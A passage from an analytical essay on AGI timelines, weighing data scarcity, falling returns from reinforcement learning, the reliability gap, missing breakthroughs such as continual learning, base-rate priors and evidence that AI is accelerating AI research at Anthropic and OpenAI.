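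A shortage of training text wouldn't stop progress. Developers can train on the same text several times, though the benefit eventually runs out, and they can have models write new text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) address how to train well when data are limited. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own checked answers. So the shortage is likely to be worst in work that people rarely write down and computers can't check.

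So far it hasn't noticeably slowed the progress of the leading models. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that Epoch AI's index of model capabilities was growing by 15 points a year, about the rate that Epoch had measured since 2024.

### Falling returns from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gets round the data shortage, but it learns little from each attempt. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the result carries at most

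−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits of information.

That limit is one bit when *p* is 50% and 0.08 bits when *p* is 1%. It is the same for a task that takes a minute and one that takes a month, but the month-long attempt uses far more compute, so learning this way should take steadily more compute as tasks get longer. Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold improved results only as much as letting the model compute 100 times longer on each question.

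Developers can also no longer scale up reinforcement learning cheaply. When it cost 1% as much as pre-training, a developer could do ten times more of it and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, doing ten times more reinforcement learning makes the total cost 5.5 times larger. The launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that xAI had reached equal spending on the two.

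Yet time horizons kept doubling about every four months into 2026. Developers can get more from each attempt by rewarding intermediate steps, and better pre-training gives the next round of training a stronger start. If returns to training do fall sharply, the main effect will be that progress needs more compute. A forecaster who has already allowed for slower compute growth should therefore lengthen their timeline only slightly.

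### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

METR put the Mythos preview's time horizon for 50% success at 16 hours or more, roughly five times its horizon for 80% success. If time horizons double every four months, a fivefold increase takes about nine months, so once AI can do a task half the time, it should manage it four times out of five within a year.

Higher standards take longer. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

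1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86. The horizon for 99% success is then about 200 times shorter than *h*, or roughly five minutes, and it would take more than two and a half years to catch up with today's 50% horizon. METR's tasks can't really measure 99% reliability, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that reliability causes a delay of a few years at most, unless the curve gets steeper.

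In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP's *50*), Lifland said he expects the curve to flatten eventually, as AI gets better at noticing and correcting its own mistakes, but that this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

Many jobs don't need 99% reliability, since people make mistakes and their colleagues check the work. Where the work is easy to check, an AI can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. This works for a program with good tests, but not for medical treatment or a negotiation, where the first attempt changes the situation.

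### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers charity, describes the argument that scaling has helped mainly with such tasks. It contrasts diagnosing a patient correctly, which AI could already do, with guiding the patient through six months of treatment and responding as their needs change.

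The best measurements of this gap come from programming, and even they disagree. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this estimate is too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about four times.

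A simple model from the AI Futures Project shows how much this disagreement matters. Kokotajlo assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. Reaching 20 takes 21 months from his own estimate of 2, 13 months from the survey's 4, and 38 months from 1.1, which is near the middle of METR's range. Even the pessimistic measurement adds only about a year and a half to his date. The delay would be longer if AI were improving more slowly at messy work, as well as being further behind on it. We can't tell from programming whether this is happening, because programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to check.

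### Predicted limits that fell, and one that held

AI models have often mastered benchmarks soon after people cited them as evidence of a lasting weakness. When ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, appeared in March 2025, leading language models scored below 5%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

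These cases are good evidence that a low test score need not indicate a lasting obstacle. They are weaker evidence about real work, where no published score shows when an obstacle has been overcome. Driverless cars, which had to work outside a test, took much longer than their developers predicted.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012: Google's Sergey Brin expects ordinary people to have access within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
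| 2016: Ford plans a high-volume driverless car for ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| 2019: Elon Musk expects over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Self-driving cars took eight years to reach the public, 60% longer than the five Brin predicted, and were then available only in one suburban area with wide roads and good weather. Waymo didn't open its service to everyone in San Francisco until 2024.

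The long delay in self-driving cars came largely from the difficulty of handling rare situations. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a car that handles 99% of trips is nowhere near good enough. Regulation also slowed deployment. Most intellectual work tolerates far more errors than driving does, so a similarly long delay is less likely for AGI. The precedent is more relevant to forecasts that AI will run hospitals or power grids without supervision.

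### Whether surprises favour delay

Halstead writes that unknown unknowns should move the median AGI forecast later, and Lifland treats them the same way. Past AI forecasts only partly support this adjustment. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, which was too early, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040, which may prove too late. A model by the economist Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With the newer data, it gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

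When the AI Futures Project found faults in its modelling, the corrections tended to slow its forecast, while new evidence about AI mostly moved its dates earlier. A revised treatment of automated research slowed the forecast in December 2025, and in August 2026 the project removed an approximation that would have made progress look too fast.

Faults in a model may tend to make research look quicker than it is, because a modeller can forget a necessary step. But modellers can also leave out things that speed research up. The group's model omits the automation of chip design and production, for example, so Lifland and Halstead both shorten their estimates of the time from an automated coder to more advanced AI. Halstead also applied a six-month minimum, with a 25% probability, to the step from automated coder to AI that matches top experts, in case some unknown part of the work can't be rushed.

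Simple arithmetic is a better argument for the asymmetry. Lifland's threshold for an automated coder, a horizon of about 125 years, is some 16 doublings beyond the Mythos preview's 80% horizon. At four months each, those doublings would take 5.4 years. They would take 3.8 years if each took 5% less time than the one before, and 8.1 years if each took 5% more. An error of the same size therefore adds 2.7 years if the doublings slow down but removes only 1.6 if they speed up. Lifland thinks they are more likely to speed up, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. But he told AXRP that the shape of this acceleration is very hard to estimate, which he considers one of the method's two biggest weaknesses.

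An asymmetry of this kind makes the average date later but doesn't change the median. If a four-year forecast is equally likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, AGI arrives in two years or in eight. The average is five years, but the chance of AGI within four is still 50%. A forecaster needs evidence that forecasts like hers usually turn out too early to justify a later median. Company deadlines have usually been too early, but forecasts that extend measured trends in AI have not, and several since 2020 have been too late. For trend-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's choice to keep the median and widen the range looks better justified than Lifland's extra year and a half, as long as most of the widening is on the late side.

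## The chance that new algorithms are needed

Scarce data and unreliable models slow AI progress, but with enough work current methods could still lead to AGI. If AGI requires a method that nobody has invented, current methods won't be enough, and when AGI arrives depends on when somebody invents the new one.

### Telling a breakthrough from steady improvement

Researchers publish thousands of improvements to AI every year, and most of them do what an older method did with less computing power. One way to recognise a breakthrough is to ask how much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If *C*(old) and *C*(new) are the amounts each needs to reach a given level of performance, then a steady improvement keeps the ratio

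*C*(old) / *C*(new)

roughly constant as the level rises. It belongs to ordinary algorithmic progress, which forecasters already extrapolate. With a breakthrough, the ratio keeps growing until nobody could supply the compute, or the old method never reaches the level at all.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, passes this test fairly well. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and compress it into a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps every earlier word available and learns which ones to use. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that recurrent networks predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers did, but stopped improving after roughly a hundred words, while transformers kept improving. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the compute saved by switching to transformers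 grows with scale, which was not true of most other improvements they tested.

It is harder to say whether reasoning models were a breakthrough or a refinement. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a way to make one. DeepSeek gave an ordinary language model mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it for correct answers. The model learned to write out long chains of steps and check them, and its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. But Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models without this training do at least as well if they get a few hundred attempts at each problem and only the best one counts. This suggests the training mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach, which is closer to refinement. Someone who needs one answer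 and can't check hundreds might still call the training a breakthrough.

Either way, the measured trends already include discoveries of this size. METR's time horizon has grown faster since reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that researchers will keep making such discoveries. She should add a delay only if she thinks AGI depends on a discovery that will take longer to make than the earlier ones did.

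### Learning continuously from experience

A language model's weights, the numbers that store its knowledge, stay fixed once its training ends. So it starts each task without the knowledge an employee picks up in a few months, such as whom to ask and which reports people use, unless someone has written it down.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on each day's work, but training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989. Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tried one version of the remedy in 2025. Their model wrote its own notes on a passage and trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% for a model that trained on the passage alone. As the model trained on more passages, its accuracy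 on the earlier ones gradually fell.

The problem was still open in 2026. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August, named continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems in an April interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The evidence that the gap is closing is indirect. Models now complete software tasks that take an expert many hours, so written notes and a long prompt evidently partly make up for the lack of continual learning. But a task of that length requires little of what a person learns over months.

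AGI might not need a true solution if developers can retrain models often enough. In *AI 2027*, a company updates its model's weights every day. A developer could also pool the experience of thousands of copies, which no employer can do with human workers. But Toby Ord pointed out to Wiblin that some experience can't be hurried. He compares a newly trained superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but wouldn't have lived through a business cycle or learned the culture of a particular company. He guesses that reaching a senior level would take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. If AGI has to do senior jobs too, some of that time would add to the wait for a discovery.

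### Learning from few examples

By age 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. Alibaba's 36 trillion training tokens correspond to about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis includes the ability to learn from a few examples in his list of gaps.

The comparison changes if it includes what children see. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, estimates that a typical language model trains on about 60 terabytes of text, according to the Vietnamese report Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if her eyes send two megabytes a second to her brain, she has taken in over 100 terabytes. By this count, a child needs as much data as a language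 model, but of a different kind. However, what she sees usually changes little from one second to the next, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn from. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason without this visual data.

Models have become much better at learning from examples in a prompt. Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few worked examples of an unfamiliar rule and asks the solver to apply it to a new case. 80,000 Hours reports that the puzzles' designer, François Chollet, is among the researchers who think the current approach is fatally flawed and needs new ideas, which might take time to discover. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is evidence against the view that models can't learn new rules from a few examples. It is weaker evidence about learning in general, because developers had a year to prepare for this type of puzzle and training a leading model still takes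 trillions of tokens.

AGI may not have to learn as efficiently as people do. A developer can train a model once, however inefficiently, and then make as many copies as it likes. The inefficiency matters most where no more examples can be obtained, as with a rare disease or the strategy of a single company. AI could do a great deal of intellectual work before such cases limited it, but probably not nearly all of it.

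### Models of the physical world

A world model predicts what will happen if a system takes a certain action. Given the present state *s* and an action *u*, it estimates the next state:

*s*(next) = *f*(*s*, *u*).

The system can then try out sequences of actions on the model before acting. LeCun thinks language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, and said at Davos that he couldn't imagine building agents without that ability. He wants systems to learn it from video by predicting what happens to objects rather than predicting every pixel. For example, they would predict that a glass pushed off a table will break, but not where each splinter will land.

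His best evidence is the state of robotics. He notes that AI can pass a bar exam, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. His own approach has had some success. In June 2025 his team at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video and 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. A robot using the model to plan picked up unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar laboratory and put them in the right place in 65–80% of attempts. That is a high success rate for so little robot data, though a household robot would need a much higher one. In a report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) doubts that video alone is enough, because watching doesn't teach an agent how to act.

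Language models seem to form some picture of the world from text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board internally. When they altered that internal board, the model's predictions changed to match. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan and found that its internal map contained streets that don't exist. The model gave almost perfect directions, but when they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. A model can therefore predict well in familiar conditions and still fail when something unusual happens, which is when a world model is most useful.

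LeCun's claim is hardest to reconcile with how well AI programs. An AI that works on software for hours has to anticipate what its changes will do, and current models often succeed. AGI only has to do intellectual work, so a poor grasp of physical objects would limit it in engineering and laboratory science, but much less in law or finance. That weakness would be a far more serious obstacle for the machines that AI Impacts asks about, which must also do physical jobs.

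### What researchers expect

Of the well-known researchers, LeCun is the most pessimistic about present methods. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that builds world models, and in July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has staked his company on this view, so he presumably believes it, but he also has a commercial reason to promote it.

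Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that models lacked continual learning and couldn't yet use computers well. He thought these problems were solvable but hard, and based his estimate on his experience of how long such work usually takes. The interview predates a year of rapid progress with AI agents, so his estimate may have changed.

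Hassabis said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" and put AGI five to ten years away. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. That profile gives his earlier estimate as three to five years, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about what he said and when. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents. He has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention.

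The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* argues that Hassabis's list of gaps doesn't fit his predicted dates, because the gaps are longstanding research problems and he doesn't seem sure that the list is complete. When the post was written, his dates were several years later than they are now.

Daniel Kokotajlo's only serious doubts are about continual learning and the amount of data AI needs. These overlap with Hassabis's list, and both men expect a solution soon. They disagree with LeCun mainly about whether researchers can add the missing abilities to language models or have to start again with something else.

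In the best-known survey on this question, which accompanied the AAAI report, 76% of those who answered said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robotics, so the 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people.

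Respondents may also have favoured older approaches more than the field as a whole does. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. AAAI ran the survey between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new or didn't yet exist.

Respondents could answer "unlikely" because they think scaling must be combined with ordinary refinement, even if they don't expect a breakthrough to be necessary. The answers also don't show how long respondents thought it would take to find any missing method. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's list of shortcomings includes continual learning, long-term planning, episodic memory and causal reasoning. This list closely resembles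 that of Hassabis, who expects AGI within three years.

### How long the wait might be

Suppose the missing breakthroughs arrive at random, one after another, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that *k* of them take longer than *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*) × [1 + λ*t* + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1) / (*k*−1)!].

At one breakthrough every five years, the median wait is about 3.5 years for one, 8.4 for two and 13.4 for three.

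Nobody knows how many AGI needs. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance to none, 30% to one and 20% to two, then

chance that nothing is missing after *t* years = 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−λ*t*) × (1 + λ*t*)).

After five years the chance is 74%, or 88% at twice the discovery rate. The table gives it for other periods and rates.

| Average rate of discovery | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
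|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 years | 56% | 64% | 74% | 88% |
| One every 5 years | 61% | 74% | 88% | 98% |
| One every 2.5 years | 70% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

The 50%, 30% and 20% are guesses. LeCun would presumably put the chance that none is needed close to zero, and Kokotajlo well above half. The discovery rate is also a guess, though it can be based partly on past breakthroughs. Counting from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet showed what large neural networks could do, there have been three breakthroughs in 14 years (AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models), or about one every five years. A stricter count would leave out reasoning models and give one every seven years, while a looser count could add image generation by diffusion and learning from human feedback to the original three and give about one every three years.

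This count also includes whatever researchers happened to find, whereas AGI may depend on one particular discovery. The invention of the transformer does not imply that continual learning will be achieved within five years.

Searching for a missing breakthrough delays AGI only if it takes longer than the other work. Suppose AGI needs five more years of scaling and refinement, which can continue while researchers look for what is missing. If they make one breakthrough every five years, the search adds an average of 1.7 years. The median stays at five years, because there is a 74% chance that no breakthrough will still be missing by then, but the date by which AGI is 90% likely moves from five years away to about eleven. The same search adds about three years to a one-year forecast and less than a month to a 24-year one. Wars and pandemics, by contrast, add most to long forecasts.

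Developers also need time to make use of a discovery. OpenAI took three years to get from the transformer to GPT-3, while DeepSeek followed o1 within months. A two-year lag would raise the average delay on the five-year forecast from 1.7 years to about 2.25. But research teams can look for several methods at once. If two are missing and each independently takes an average of five years to find, the median wait for both is 6.1 years, compared with 8.4 if teams looked for them one after the other.

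In this model, Hassabis's dates are hard to reconcile with his list of gaps. One breakthrough every five years gives a 39% chance of at least one within two and a half years, and a 9% chance of at least two. For an even chance of at least two in that time, breakthroughs would have to arrive every 18 months. He may think discovery has become much faster, or that researchers have already found most of what is missing.

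### Counting the years without success

The waiting-time model doesn't account for how long researchers have already been trying to build AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, bases an estimate mainly on that history. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort the field was making and that it hadn't yet produced AGI. He then asks what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

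Laplace's rule of succession gives one answer. After 64 years without success, it puts the chance of success in the next year at 1 in 66 and the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%. But the rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, which is absurd. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower starting probability of 1 in *X*. With his preferred settings, the chance of success in the year after *n* failures is

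1 / (*X* + *n*).

He chose *X* by considering comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. His central value is 300, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000. With *X* at 300, the annual chance was about 0.27% in 2021, and the chance by 2036 was 4%. Another year of failure barely lowers the annual chance, because it adds only one to a denominator of over 360.

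Counting years treats 1960 and 2020 alike, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson repeated the calculation using growth in research effort and growth in computing power in place of years, and got 8% and 15%. He then combined the three versions, gave an initial 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built, and set the weights by intuition. His central result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

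The method ignores progress by design. It would give the same answer whether today's AI could barely form a sentence or could do an expert's work for hours, as long as it fell short of AGI. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence, and by 2026 the adjustment matters more than the starting point. If a forecaster thinks the progress of the past five years was ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as it was otherwise, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 8% to about 47%. The factor of ten is another guess, but almost any reasonable value would change the result more than Davidson's own choices about *X* do.

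The approach may still be useful for a single problem on which progress is hard to see. Researchers have known for 37 years, since 1989, that neural networks forget. Even with a starting probability of one in five, Davidson's formula gives only an 11% chance of a solution within the next five years, compared with 63% in the waiting-time model. But few people worked on the problem for most of those 37 years. If a forecaster counts work instead of years, and expects as much work in the next five years as in all the years before, the formula gives nearly 50%. The arrival date of continual learning may therefore depend largely on how much more work researchers are now doing on it.

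### Whether AI could find the missing methods

AI could shorten the wait for new algorithms by doing some of the research. In late 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, said that AI models increasingly help build their successors and that this is behind the recent leap in Google's models (Business Standard, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). Kokotajlo expects such help to also lead to breakthroughs. In *AI 2027*, thousands of automated researchers discover how to give a model a richer memory than written notes and how to train it more efficiently on difficult tasks.

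Past breakthroughs give this view some support, because they mostly recombined existing ideas. Researchers had been adding attention, the mechanism by which a transformer consults earlier words, to recurrent networks since 2014. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer by keeping attention and removing the recurrent part. DeepSeek's training method relied on reinforcement learning, which is decades old. A large number of AI researchers that try many combinations and keep what works might find more breakthroughs of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already does this on smaller problems by repeatedly rewriting programs and keeping the versions that score best. In 2025 it found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices, the first such improvement in 56 years.

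Ord thinks that whether current AI models could find a missing idea depends on the kind of idea. If progress is mainly hill climbing, in which researchers make small changes and keep those that help, current models may be able to do it. They haven't yet shown that they can produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the proposal that networks of simple units could think. He was impressed when AI disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by linking two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But people had already posed that question, whereas nobody could have asked the questions that information theory answers before Claude Shannon invented it.

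Hassabis has proposed a test for this sort of originality. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The equivalent for AI research would be to train a model on text from before 2017 and see whether it invents the transformer.

AI may also need the missing ability before it can do the research that would produce it. This is most plausible for continual learning. A good researcher develops a sense of which ideas are promising over years of experiments, and a model that begins each project from its notes may never develop that sense. Learning from few examples matters too, because a laboratory can afford only a few of its largest training runs and must draw conclusions from those. A poor understanding of the physical world would hardly matter, since AI research happens almost entirely on computers.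 If LeCun is right that AI lacks world models, today's language models might still help develop the systems that replace them.

Testing would limit the speed-up in any case. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so small experiments would have understated it, and large ones need chips and time however many AI researchers there are. If thinking and programming take half the time needed to make a discovery and large experiments take the other half, and AI speeds up only the first half, by a factor of ten, discovery would be 1.8 times as fast. The chance that nothing is still missing after five years would then rise from 74% to 86%.

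Even that is probably too optimistic, because it assumes AI helps equally in every case. In half of the example's futures, nothing is missing, so faster discovery makes no difference. In the other half, AI lacks something important. If researchers need it too, AI would speed up the search much less than tenfold, and the chance after five years would stay closer to 74%.

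## Weighing the delays against faster progress

AI now helps with its own development, and faster research can cancel a delay. Suppose *W* years of work remain at today's pace, progress until AGI runs at an average of *m* times that pace, and interruptions come at a hazard rate *h* with a net delay *d*. The work takes *W* / *m* years. Interruptions lengthen this by the expected delay, so

expected wait = (*W* / *m*) × (1 + *hd*).

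If interruptions have a 4% chance of happening each year and each delays progress by three years, they lengthen any wait by 12%, and a 12% faster pace cancels them. Interruptions would cancel a doubled pace only if *hd*, the yearly rate times the years lost, were 1, for example at 10% a year and ten years lost each time. The highest estimate for a war over Taiwan, 11% a year with two years lost, gives an *hd* of 0.22. Adding nuclear war, pandemics, depressions and financial crashes at the highest rates used earlier brings the total to about 0.44. A pace about 44% faster than today's would make up for all of these, though the total excludes deliberate pauses.

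### What the formula hides

The formula gives only an average. If ten years of work remain at today's pace, but the pace doubles and interruptions occur at a rate of 10% a year and add ten years each, the average wait is ten years, the same as with today's pace and no interruptions. But AGI has a 61% chance of arriving in five years, without any interruption, a 30% chance of taking 15 years, and a 9% chance of taking 25 or more. The median wait has halved to five years although the average hasn't changed, because the faster pace shortens the wait in every case and interruptions add long delays in only a minority of cases.

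The pace may also change. If it doubles every two years, ten years of work takes 4.3 years, so *m* is 2.3. How long an interruption delays AGI then depends on why the pace is rising. If it rises because factories keep adding chips, losing the whole first year delays AGI by only about three months, since researchers do the missed work later at a faster pace. If it rises because AI itself is getting better at research, the pace stops rising until research resumes, so the delay is the full year.

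The hazard *h* may also rise with the pace *m*, as it would if governments react to what AI can do rather than to the passing of time. If *h* is proportional to *m*, the expected delay is the same at any pace. With ten years of work, three-year interruptions and a hazard of 4% at today's pace, that delay is 1.2 years. Doubling the pace then cuts the average wait to 6.2 years, compared with 5.6 if the hazard stayed at 4%. If the hazard rose with the square of the pace, speeding up beyond about 2.9 times today's pace would make AGI arrive later on average.

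### How much faster progress has become

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The AI Futures Project reports that by early 2026 Kokotajlo had lowered his own estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Going from 210 days to four months means progress is about 1.7 times as fast.

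That factor belongs in *m* only if *W* comes from the older trend. A forecaster who extends the four-month doubling time has already counted the acceleration since 2024. She should set *m* above 1 only if she expects progress to speed up again.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has grown at nearly the same rate since 2024, so it gives little sign of a second acceleration in released models. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks at the company and judged overall, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the pace of progress had doubled, though it wouldn't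 be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The result depends on how METR measured it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and counting every developer's models gives 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster than it was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably argue that there was one jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Even if only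 one company has sped up, its pace may determine when AGI arrives.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, explains how much help from AI a doubled pace would require. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, which gives

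speed-up of labour = (speed-up of algorithmic progress)².

The result is a speed-up of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a similar figure from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who thought on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive. That was about double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered them quickly and making an employee faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

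A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller effect. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the smaller team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, each remaining person is about 1.7 times as productive. A team that was 12 times as productive should be willing to give up over 90% of its staff. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, and the two companies use different models. Still, the gap is wide enough to make the 12-fold figure hard to accept as a measure of output.

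The companies also measure how much research AI can do alone. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 35% of the time at launching them.

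The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks such data undermine the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and that on OpenAI's real work, the length of task AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's percentages fit both his view and its opposite. If success falls with task length along METR's curve, the horizon for 50% success rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests. The horizon for 80% success rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, because each curve rests on two data points and the figures for 80% lie well outside the range OpenAI measured. But they suggest that agents are quickly getting better at long tasks while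 still failing at many short ones. If that continues, AI could do much of the research under supervision long before anyone could leave it to work alone.

Revenue is weaker evidence of acceleration. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing by 3–4x a year and Anthropic by 10x. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster.

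### Whether the pace will keep rising

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR read both versions and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public report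 understated the acceleration overall.

By November Anthropic had changed its position. It wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met that threshold. The August statement is therefore poor evidence against a doubled pace today. It's still unclear whether the doubling will last, because the evidence covers one year and depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can test.

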